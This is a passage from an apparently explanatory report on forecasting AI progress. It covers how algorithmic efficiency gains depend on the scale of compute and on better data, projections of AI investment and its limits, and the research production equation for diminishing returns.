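The first version of the paper extended the projection to 2025 and estimated that efficiency had risen 21,400-fold since 2017, with compute growing as it actually did. Forethought compares this with a rise of only 155-fold when compute is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Over eight years, the first rise amounts to 14.4 doublings, or one every 6.7 months, and the second to 7.3 doublings, or one every 13.2 months. Larger runs therefore account for about half of the measured growth rate.

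The 155-fold figure fits the experiments reasonably well. Dividing it by the 2.6-fold gain from other inventions leaves about 60-fold for the Transformer at 10¹⁸ FLOP. This is between the 26-fold gain in the first version's experiments and the 91-fold gain that version projects for 2017 compute levels. The first version also gives only 20-fold progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but this can't be right if the Transformer alone gave a larger gain in a smaller run. The 21,400-fold figure is less reliable, because the revised paper drops it and lowers the Transformer's projected gain in 2023 from 725-fold to 352-fold.

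With these numbers, a forecaster can split efficiency growth into two parts:

g_A = g₀ + ε × g_C

Here g₀ is the growth rate of efficiency with compute held constant, and g_C is the growth rate of compute in a training run. Along the actual path, g_A was 1.25, while g₀ was 0.63. Compute grew about 4.2 times a year, so g_C was 1.44 and ε is (1.25 − 0.63) / 1.44, or 0.43. Each tenfold increase in compute thus raises measured efficiency 2.7-fold without any new invention. The revised paper implies a lower ε of about a third, since the combined gain over an LSTM from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction rises from 77-fold at 2017 compute levels to about 1,300-fold at 2023 levels.

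Using 0.43, a slowdown in compute has the following effect:

| Yearly growth of training runs | Yearly efficiency gain | Doubling time of efficiency | Yearly growth of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 times | 3.5 times | 6.7 months | 14.6 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 9.0 months | 5.1 times |
| None | 1.9 times | 13.2 months | 1.9 times |

Researchers invent at the same rate in every row. Measured efficiency growth still falls because they no longer get the extra gain from using existing inventions in larger runs. A real slowdown would probably also leave them with less compute for experiments, which would lower g₀.

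Even the bottom row may be too optimistic, because most of the 155-fold gain came from the one-time invention of the Transformer. The remaining gain was 2.6-fold over eight years, so efficiency doubled about once every six years. A forecaster who projects a 1.9-fold gain each year at constant compute is in effect assuming that an advance as important as the Transformer will occur about every eight years.

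*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests, however, that developers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were planning large runs. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent, which would raise g₀. Forethought adds that each new scale of compute may open up its own set of possible improvements, so slow progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP is weak evidence about progress at a constant 10²⁷ FLOP.

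The split also matters for proposals to limit AI development. One draft international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and restrict research into better algorithms, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Forethought argues that if much of that fall depended on larger runs, the cap would stay effective for longer on its own and restricting research would be less necessary.

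### Doubts about the extrapolation, and other evidence

The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the projections go up to about 10²³. Anson Ho of Epoch AI agrees that scale-dependence matters but calls this extrapolation heroic, since the relation between scale and efficiency could change with scale. The LSTM's exponent is also uncertain. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well but have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap between LSTMs and Transformers.

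It is also unclear whether scale-dependence explains the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues at all. Most of the models they used came after the Transformer. Replying to an essay by Steven Byrnes, a reader pointed out that if later Transformers had been no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should in principle have found little progress after 2018. But the fit may not have separated the effect of time from that of compute, because compute grew over time. Gundlach and colleagues show how two changes could produce a gain of thousands of times, but not that the 2024 estimate reflects this effect.

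*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI, supports the general idea with different methods. Josephson sorts advances into two classes. Compute-independent advances help in both small and larger models, while compute-dependent advances help only with a lot of compute and may do harm without it. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tested several methods on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold, whereas published estimates for the Transformer, which the team classed as compute-dependent, range from 10-fold to 50-fold. Josephson guesses that compute-dependent advances account for about 99 per cent of the cumulative gain.

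That share is not comparable with the 88 per cent that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the Transformer and Chinchilla. Under Josephson's definition, a method whose gain grows with scale still counts as compute-independent if it helps small models too. Josephson's team tested at only one scale, so it had to classify methods partly by whether they appear only in the largest published models. One of the three compute-independent methods, FlashAttention, makes training faster without reducing the number of operations, so some of the 3.5-fold gain may not be algorithmic efficiency in the sense of A.

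Mixture-of-experts models may be a newer example of an advance whose benefit depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues give them a constant 2-fold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a LessWrong post about the Gundlach paper, says one reason older studies found smaller gains is that they ignored how much training text each design needs. For the same compute, mixture-of-experts and dense models need very different amounts per active parameter, so ignoring this puts the mixture-of-experts model at a disadvantage.

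*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) statistically separates the contributions of compute, progress shared across developers, and each developer's own methods. Compute at the frontier grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while shared progress raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. On a log scale, compute accounts for about four fifths of the combined gain from these two factors. But developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed to reach a given capability, so a company's own methods can matter more than years of shared progress. A single efficiency trend for the whole industry leaves out most of that variation.

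### Better data

Better data could not have contributed much to the 2024 estimate, because training on better text does little to reduce a model's loss on a fixed, unrelated body of text. It raises benchmark scores much more, which may partly explain why the benchmark-based estimates in the last section are higher.

The argument that better data drove much of the progress starts from how little else has changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. At tenfold a year, Ho's best guess for software progress including post-training, efficiency would have risen about a million-fold between them, and their architectures don't look different enough to explain that. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that few of the field's large improvements have been truly algorithmic. Millidge's main exception is reinforcement learning on problems whose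 answers a program can check, and this also depends on having the right problems.

Ho cites the revenue of Surge AI, a data supplier, which had passed $1 billion by August 2025. This shows that developers value better data, but not how much compute it saves. Distillation gives a more direct measure of the savings. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. Yet some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress, and Ho is not convinced that data and scale-dependence together explain all of it.

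*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 experiment described on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares data and methods directly. The researchers collected a published training recipe and a public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with only 3.7 for moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one.

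The researchers describe the two gains as mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. But they estimate that both changes together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains (12.0 × 3.7) gives 44-fold. The gains therefore don't multiply when expressed as compute, much as in the ablations of Gundlach and colleagues.

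The 12-fold gain may not carry over to frontier models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully selected text, while a large one can learn from mediocre text and would have too little to train on after strict filtering. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering helps at low compute, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. The experiment may also understate the value of the recipes, since many newer methods exist to keep very large runs stable, and that benefit doesn't show up in a small run. Most of the newer datasets are selected from the same web scrape, and developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so far. Gains from synthetic data or experts' work don't have that limit, but the experiment did not test them.

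### Byrnes's tally and the replies

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, Steven Byrnes tries to list everything that could have made training more efficient. Byrnes puts the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction in a separate category and estimates that all other improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 have raised efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30 per cent a year. This estimate combines gains of up to 3-fold from mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5-fold from five components that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and perhaps 2-fold from methods they left out. Byrnes lists better data and methods for handling long texts separately, as important but hard to quantify.

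Engineering that makes chips run closer to full speed has its own category, because utilisation can't exceed 100 per cent. Byrnes also suspects that some industry estimates, such as the roughly fourfold yearly gain suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, count this work twice. For example, a company might buy more chips, see utilisation drop from 60 to 40 per cent because a larger number is harder to connect, and then have engineers bring it back to 60. Counting the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counting all the new chips as extra compute would overstate effective compute.

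Byrnes checks the tally against nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Nanochat costs $73 to train, 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests this fall could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. Only the learning algorithms and the data belong in A, and together they give a factor of 40, or 1.7 per year. This is close to the factor of 1.57 per year in the September 2026 experiment, which was also at small scale. But Byrnes chose the factors to fit the total, wrote the essay quickly, and claims no expertise in training language models.

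One commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six innovations while the field had produced more than 40. The commenter listed many that DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot use in their models, including hundreds of small experts, a compressed form of attention, training to predict several tokens at once, and the Muon optimiser, which the commenter credits with about a 2-fold gain. The commenter also argued that engineering had contributed less than Byrnes first thought, because large training runs already used 30 per cent of their chips' peak speed in 2019, compared with 38 to 55 per cent in the later runs listed. Byrnes accepted some of this and raised the estimate for learning algorithms from between 3- and 5-fold to 10-fold.

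One of the paper's researchers replied that Muon, long-context methods and reinforcement learning are important but fall outside the period it covers, which is 2012 to the first half of 2023. The 12 per cent share for other inventions therefore can't be applied to 2026. Reinforcement learning is the largest omission. Ho and a colleague estimated that, on some benchmarks, early reasoning models improved as much as they would have with about ten times the pretraining compute. Another commenter argued that gains like this can't be divided between algorithms and data, because the training method and the practice problems are useless without each other.

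Scale-dependence also explains recent progress less well. Ho notes that capabilities rose over the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than larger runs do. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train supports the same explanation. However, reinforcement learning may itself depend on scale, since a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models seem to stop improving much sooner. Forethought thinks this dependence is likely but finds no conclusive evidence for it.

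### Splitting a trend before extending it

A forecaster should therefore attach a compute scale to every efficiency trend. Meta's tenfold gain, for example, applies at Llama 4 Maverick's level of performance, and a developer with a thousandth of the compute might gain much more or much less from the same recipe. The forecaster should then split the trend into g₀ and ε × g_C, ideally by training models of several sizes with an old and a new recipe and checking whether the efficiency ratio between the recipes changes. Public data rarely allow this. Epoch AI assumed a scale-free gain in its sixfold estimate because it had too few models to check whether compute requirements fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹.

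Without such a test, it is safer to use a range for ε. For example, suppose the measured gain was threefold a year while training runs grew 4.2-fold a year, and compute then stays constant for five years.

| Assumed ε | Yearly gain at constant compute | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 times | 243-fold |
| 1/3 | 1.9 times | 22-fold |
| 0.43 | 1.6 times | 11-fold |

If training runs instead kept growing 4.2-fold a year, all three assumptions would give a 243-fold gain. The higher values of ε come from comparing Transformers with LSTMs, so they probably suit a trend that begins before 2017 better than one measured only among recent models. Nobody has yet published a reliable value of ε for recent models alone.

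## Projecting how far investment can grow

Efficiency growth depends partly on spending, so a forecaster has to project investment first. That projection needs a growth rate, a ceiling and a curve that joins the two. The growth rate is fairly easy to measure once the forecaster has decided what to count, but the ceiling is much harder to estimate because past spending contains almost no information about it.

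### Choosing a spending series

Forecasters use "investment" for at least four quantities: the cost of one training run, a company's spending on research compute, its research payroll, and capital spending by firms that build data centres. A projection of physical compute should use the cost of a run, and research input (R) should include research compute and payroll. Capital spending limits how much computation anyone can buy, but AI researchers don't use most of the computation it pays for.

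Mixing these series can greatly distort growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of the models it released. For 2025, Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for research compute. Comparing the $500 million with the $9 billion gives 18-fold growth in a year, but the projected growth in research compute is only 1.8-fold.

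The cost of a final training run and the research budget can move in opposite directions. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, while its spending on research compute rose. Estimating one from the other by assuming a fixed share is also risky, because final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax.

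Company accounts report research and development expense, a broader category that includes salaries. OpenAI's was $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts described in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of the 2025 figure went to Microsoft, which rents computing capacity to OpenAI. If most of that paid for computation, OpenAI's research compute cost more than the projected $9 billion.

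Payroll is smaller than compute spending and tends to grow more slowly. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on all its staff, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170 per cent in the year to September 2026. Its compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2026 were 329 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

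### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, based on press reports, was about 7 per cent too low for compute and 23 per cent too low for total expenses.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At least $5.93 billion of that went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. R&D World reports a total research and development expense of $9.74 billion for the same six months, so compute probably made up about 60 per cent of it. Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter than in the whole first half.

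Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and testimony from its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

Both budgets are small compared with the capital spending of the companies that own most of the data centres. At the end of October 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion that year, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January's guidance.

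| Spending series | Earlier period | Later period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research compute | $5bn (2024) | $9bn (2025, projected) | 1.8 times |
| OpenAI, all research and development | $7.8bn (2024) | $19.2bn (2025) | 2.5 times |
| OpenAI, all compute | $16bn (2025) | $50bn (2026, planned) | 3.1 times |
| Anthropic, all compute and infrastructure | $2.3bn (first half of 2025) | $8.9bn (first half of 2026) | 3.8 times |
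| Anthropic, training, research and internal use | $1.2bn (first half of 2025) | $5.9bn (first half of 2026) | 4.9 times |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, capital spending | $113bn (third quarter of 2025) | $207bn (third quarter of 2026) | 1.8 times |

Over three years, investment grows sixfold at 1.8 times a year and 118-fold at 4.9 times a year. The choice of series therefore matters more than the choice of curve for a short forecast.

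Only a fraction of the capital spending can go to research. Some of it has little to do with AI. In the third quarter, for example, Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in capital spending. Much of the rest pays for computation that other customers use. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If all five used two thirds of their compute for research, as Anthropic appears to, their research would use no more than a third of the world total.

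Adding up company budgets gives a lower figure. Anthropic's compute will cost about $29 billion in 2026 if the fourth quarter resembles the third. Together with OpenAI's $50 billion, that is about a tenth of what the four data-centre owners plan to invest. Neither company spends its whole compute budget on research. The comparison is loose because AI developers' rent in 2026 covers chips the owners bought over several years, and Google expects its servers to last six years.

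### Three curves

The simplest projection is an exponential, in which spending grows by the same factor every year without limit. Let v be the spending that this trend would give at some date, and let l be the ceiling. A logistic curve follows the exponential at first and then levels off:

logistic = l × v / (l + v)

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, a 2023 forecast of when transformative AI might arrive, bends the exponential towards the ceiling with a different function:

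κ(v, l) = l × (1 − exp(−v / l))

When the trend v is small compared with the ceiling l, κ is almost equal to v. When v is several times larger than l, the exponential term is close to zero and κ is close to l. κ stays nearer to the trend than the logistic does and then bends more sharply. When v is a tenth of l, κ is 5 per cent below v and the logistic is 9 per cent below. When v equals l, κ is 63 per cent of l and the logistic is 50 per cent.

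The Direct Approach model applies κ to the cost of the largest training run:

P(t+1) = (1 + r_P/100) × P(t)

S(t+1) = (1 + r_S/100) × S(t)

I(t+1) = κ(S(t), (p/100) × P(t))

Here P is gross world product, which starts at $117 trillion in 2023, and r_P is its yearly percentage growth. S is what a training run would cost if nothing limited spending, and r_S is the growth of S. I is what developers actually invest, and p is the largest percentage of world product that anyone would spend on one run. For each simulated future, the model draws p, r_P and r_S at random.

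The median p is 0.14 per cent, which makes the ceiling about $165 billion. Spending starts at $60 million and grows by 63 per cent a year on average. It has to grow by a factor of 2,750 to reach the ceiling, which takes ln 2,750 / ln 1.627, or about 16 years. The ceiling is fixed in the table, but in the model it rises with world product, so spending reaches it about a year later.

| Years after the start | Exponential | κ curve | Logistic |
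|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | $16.5bn | $15.7bn | $15.0bn |
| 16.3 | $165bn | $104bn | $83bn |
| 18.5 | $495bn | $157bn | $124bn |
| 21.0 | $1,650bn | $165bn | $150bn |

This calibration is now out of date. The 63 per cent corresponds to Epoch AI's original range for spending growth, 34 to 91 per cent a year, which was based on the trend in the largest training runs. In October 2023 Epoch AI switched to the trend in all significant runs and raised the range to 146 to 246 per cent. At the middle of the new range, spending would reach the same ceiling in just over seven years instead of sixteen. The date when spending reaches the ceiling depends less on the ceiling itself than on the growth rate. The ceiling's 80 per cent interval runs from about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion, a factor of more than 100, but at 63 per cent growth spending would reach the upper end less than ten years after the lower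 end.

Estimated costs since then are above the original calibration for some runs and below it for others. If a chip costs $2 an hour and works at a quarter of its peak speed, both within the ranges that Epoch AI uses, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $225 million. At that rate, Grok 4 would have cost about $1.1 billion in 2025, seven times the calibration's $160 million for that year. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have cost less than $225 million, below the calibration's $260 million for 2026. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so all of these runs could have cost more.

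The $165 billion ceiling looks high once the rest of the research budget is included. Final training runs used a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. At that share, a developer that spent $165 billion on one run would spend $1.65 trillion on research compute, more than twice what the four largest data-centre owners plan to invest in 2026. Either final runs would have to take up a much larger share of research compute, or spending on a single run would level off well below $165 billion.

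### Why past spending does not reveal the ceiling

Fitting a logistic curve to past spending rarely gives a reliable estimate of the ceiling before growth has started to slow. For example, if spending starts at $1 billion and initially grows threefold a year, the first few years would look nearly the same with a ceiling of $500 billion as with one of $5 trillion.

| Year | Ceiling of $500bn | Ceiling of $5tn |
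|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0bn | $1.0bn |
| 1 | $3.0bn | $3.0bn |
| 2 | $8.8bn | $9.0bn |
| 3 | $25.6bn | $26.9bn |
| 5 | $164bn | $232bn |
| 7 | $407bn | $1,520bn |

After three years, the two curves differ by less than 5 per cent, which is smaller than the error in the press-based estimate of Anthropic's compute spending. Adjusting the growth rate when fitting the curves can shrink this gap further. If spending under the lower ceiling grows 3.05-fold a year instead of threefold, the curves never differ by more than 2 per cent in the first three years. Four years later, spending under the higher ceiling is almost four times as much as under the lower one.

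A computer will still return a best-fitting ceiling from such data, but that ceiling will depend largely on small errors in the last one or two observations. Forecasters need evidence from outside the series about what could stop the growth.

### What could limit spending

Revenue is the most direct limit, because investors will fund losses only while they expect sales to catch up. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware calculates that the company's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized, so it would have to grow by about half to cover those five deals alone. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* argues that revenue has to reach hundreds of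 billions of dollars a year, and raises the possibility that demand for products such as Claude Code is nearly saturated.

Results for the third quarter of 2026 somewhat support that worry. Anthropic's growth slowed and it returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its revenue per dollar of compute had risen from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, but the third-quarter figures imply a fall to about $1.73. One quarter is weak evidence, though, especially as Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its capacity. Some of the commitments are also less firm than the total suggests. For example, Anthropic can end its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

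Data-centre owners are reaching the limit of what they can fund from their own income. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than their operations brought in, whereas a year earlier they had $36 billion left over, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the *Financial Times*. Further growth depends more on borrowing. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of debt in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Lenders can supply much more, but their willingness to lend can change faster than a company's own cash flow.

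Chip manufacturing capacity, as well as money, limits growth. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* estimated that AI chips used about 15 per cent of chip factories' capacity. AI chip production could therefore grow less than sevenfold, or fewer than three doublings, before it filled every existing factory. Better chip designs and new capacity would allow further growth, but a significant upgrade to a factory takes about two years, according to Epoch AI.

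Large data centres take as long or longer. The developer of a site in Abilene, Texas, expected it to reach 1.2 gigawatts two years after construction began, and Meta expects its Hyperion site, which will use more than 1.5 gigawatts, to take four or five years. Epoch AI thinks the shorter time is more typical, because developers build in phases and can work on several buildings at once. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity has to grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year in 2024 and 2025.

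Physical delays already affect the spending figures. Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. A forecaster who fitted a curve to the lower number would mistake a supply problem for falling demand.

A ceiling set as a share of world output is the loosest limit on investment, but it applies to the whole industry. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending would approach an annualized $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of gross world product. At 70 per cent growth a year, roughly the recent rate for the largest data-centre owners, spending would rise from $1 trillion to 2 per cent of a $117 trillion world product in 1.6 years, 5 per cent in 3.3 years and 10 per cent in 4.6 years. Even a forecaster who accepts a very generous ceiling of 10 per cent should therefore expect the present growth rate to end around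 2031, unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster.

Individual developers can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of existing compute. Epoch AI gives an example in which two developers together start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their supply each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. After that, they can't grow faster than the industry.

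### When forecasters expect a slowdown

Several forecasts from 2025 put the slowdown near the end of the decade. Redwood Research multiplied annual growth in spending (2.6 times) by growth in computation per dollar (1.35 times) to get 3.5-fold annual growth in training compute. It expected this growth to slow by about 2029 as investment or factory capacity ran short. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts a slowdown at about the same time from funding limits alone, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

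In May 2025, the forecaster Eli Lifland projected that training compute would grow 4.5-fold a year until 2028, and that growth would then slow to 1.55-fold a year by 2031. A tenfold increase takes about a year and a half at the first rate and more than five years at the second. Lifland took the lower rate from two other forecasters, who had compared two ways of reaching it. One multiplies 1.3-fold yearly growth in chip production by a 1.2-fold yearly gain in chip efficiency. The other multiplies 1.1-fold yearly growth in investment by 1.4-fold yearly growth in performance per dollar. Both give about 1.55, and both assume that AI spending would by then grow about as slowly as spending in a mature industry.

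Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's own spending forecasts, as reported in the press in 2025, imply slower compute growth from about 2028. In their model, AI agents would then first reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute kept growing at its past rate.

By May 2026, Epoch AI had argued that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, fourfold growth in their supply would require total capital spending to more than double every year. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7 per cent of world GDP. Epoch AI concludes that compute growth must slow within a few years unless AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

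None of these forecasts has failed yet, since all of them expected fast growth to last until at least 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than in 2026, and Alphabet also expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest data-centre owners will probably spend $1 trillion between them that year. Bank of America estimates that spending in 2027 will be up to $1.16 trillion, about $163 billion more than the companies could cover from their own cash.

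The supply of computation would keep growing even if spending slowed. Companies that invest the same amount every year still add chips faster than old ones wear out, at least for a few years, and the new chips are better. Redwood Research expects a lag of perhaps two or three years between slower compute growth and slower AI progress. A model that uses yearly capital spending directly as research input will therefore show efficiency growth falling too early.

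### Whether efficiency gains raise or lower spending

The projection so far treats spending as independent of algorithmic efficiency, but better methods change how much computation is worth buying. The direction of this effect became a public dispute in early 2025, after DeepSeek trained V3 with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. Many commentators concluded that AI companies would now need less compute and buy fewer chips. Others, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently lowers the cost of using it so much that total consumption rises.

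Epoch AI argued in response that spending would probably rise, but that the Jevons paradox is a poor reason to think so. In modern energy markets, greater efficiency usually reduces total consumption. In water markets it has often increased it. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution (η), which measures how readily buyers switch between AI and other goods when the relative price changes. In the standard textbook form, spending on AI relative to spending on everything else is proportional to

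price^(1 − η)

Suppose better methods halve the price of a given AI service. Relative spending on AI then doubles if η is 2, does not change if η is 1, and falls by 29 per cent if η is 0.5.

The history of computers suggests that η can change over time. The cost of computation fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 per cent of GDP in 2000, then declined as a share of GDP even though prices kept falling. Epoch AI attributes this to saturation, since a person who already has a good phone gains little from a second one. AI spending could follow the same course once most people have a model that handles their routine tasks.

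Epoch AI expects AI to differ because it can replace labour. In early 2025, all computing hardware accounted for about 0.6 per cent of US GDP, and workers' pay for about 60 per cent. If AI could do any job, businesses might spend as much on computation as they now spend on workers, which would raise computation's share of GDP 100-fold. Better methods also make large training runs more attractive to frontier developers, because each unit of compute yields more capability. Distillation is an exception because it mostly helps others copy existing models.

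The main empirical evidence is that compute spending rose more than a thousandfold during the years when efficiency improved fastest. This rules out the claim that efficiency gains always reduce spending. But we can't estimate η from it, because investment also pays for efficiency gains, and expected profits could have driven both spending and efficiency.

Evidence from 2026 has a similar weakness. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, and Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, yet both companies are buying more compute. While demand exceeds capacity, a developer can sell whatever compute it saves, so efficiency gains are unlikely to reduce its purchases. The effect of efficiency on purchases will be easier to test once supply has caught up with demand.

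The Direct Approach model samples spending growth and efficiency growth independently, so it can't represent any effect of efficiency on spending. If efficiency gains raise spending, fast algorithmic progress will tend to come with more investment, and the true range of outcomes will be wider than the model's. If AI markets saturate, fast progress will tend to come with lower spending, and the true range will be narrower than the model's.

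## Estimating diminishing returns from research effort

To predict efficiency from projected investment, forecasters need to know how much improvement a given amount of research produces, and how fast that improvement shrinks as researchers use up the easy ideas. Economists have studied the same problem for whole economies since the 1990s, and AI forecasters have adopted their equation.

### The research production equation

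The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to describe productivity growth. Applied to algorithmic efficiency, it is

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which efficiency (A) rises. R is research input, and θ is a constant that depends on the units of A and R. Dividing both sides by A turns the speed into a growth rate:

g_A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

The crowding exponent, λ, measures how much faster a field progresses when it adds researchers or experiments at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the research input doubles the rate of progress. λ is probably below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the input makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

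The difficulty exponent, β, describes how past progress affects later progress. If β is 0.5, the same research input produces half the growth rate once efficiency has risen fourfold. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep efficiency growing at the same rate forever. Paul Romer's 1990 growth model had this property, and Jones changed it because the number of researchers had risen greatly while economic growth had not.

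Suppose now that efficiency grows at a constant rate. The right-hand side of the second equation must then be constant too, so the rise in R^λ has to offset the fall in A^(−β) exactly. In growth rates, this means that λ × g_R = β × g_A, or

g_A = (λ/β) × g_R

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. A forecaster can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input, without knowing θ, λ or β.

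During steady growth, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, which is twice as much if r is 1 and four times as much if r is 0.5. An r of 1 gets the most attention because it matters for whether AI systems doing research could keep accelerating their own progress.

### One efficiency trend, several values of r

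If efficiency triples every year, g_A is 1.10. If research input doubles every year, g_R is 0.69 and r is 1.10 / 0.69, or about 1.6. If research input instead grows by 50 per cent a year, g_R is 0.41 and r is about 2.7.

The difference is large over a long forecast. After ten doublings, which raise efficiency about a thousandfold, the next doubling would take about 79 times as much research as the first if r is 1.6, but only 13 times as much if r is 2.7. Both values of r come from the same efficiency record, so they differ only because the forecaster measured research differently.

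| Yearly growth of research input | r if efficiency triples yearly | r if efficiency grows sixfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 2 times | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 times | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The numerator of r is also uncertain because some improvements depend on scale. With ε at 0.43, the threefold yearly gain shrinks to about 1.6-fold at constant compute. This lowers r from 1.6 to 0.7 if research input doubles each year.

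### Why steady growth hides λ and β

Two forecasters can agree that r is 1.6 and still disagree about the next few years. One might believe that λ is 1 and β is 0.63, and the other that λ is 0.4 and β is 0.25. Both pairs fit a past in which research input doubled and efficiency tripled every year. But if a company doubled its research input overnight, progress would become twice as fast under the first pair and only 1.3 times as fast under the second. So forecasting the effect of slower investment also requires both exponents.

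To separate them, researchers need enough observations, including periods when research input changed, such as during a hiring boom or a budget cut, and efficiency did not simply follow the same smooth curve. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, point out that the equation has three unknown constants, so even a perfect fit requires efficiency measurements from at least four dates. If the logarithms of A and R have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the actual size multiplied by 1 − ρ². For US productivity and the number of researchers, ρ is 0.974, which reduces 67 yearly observations to the equivalent of about three.

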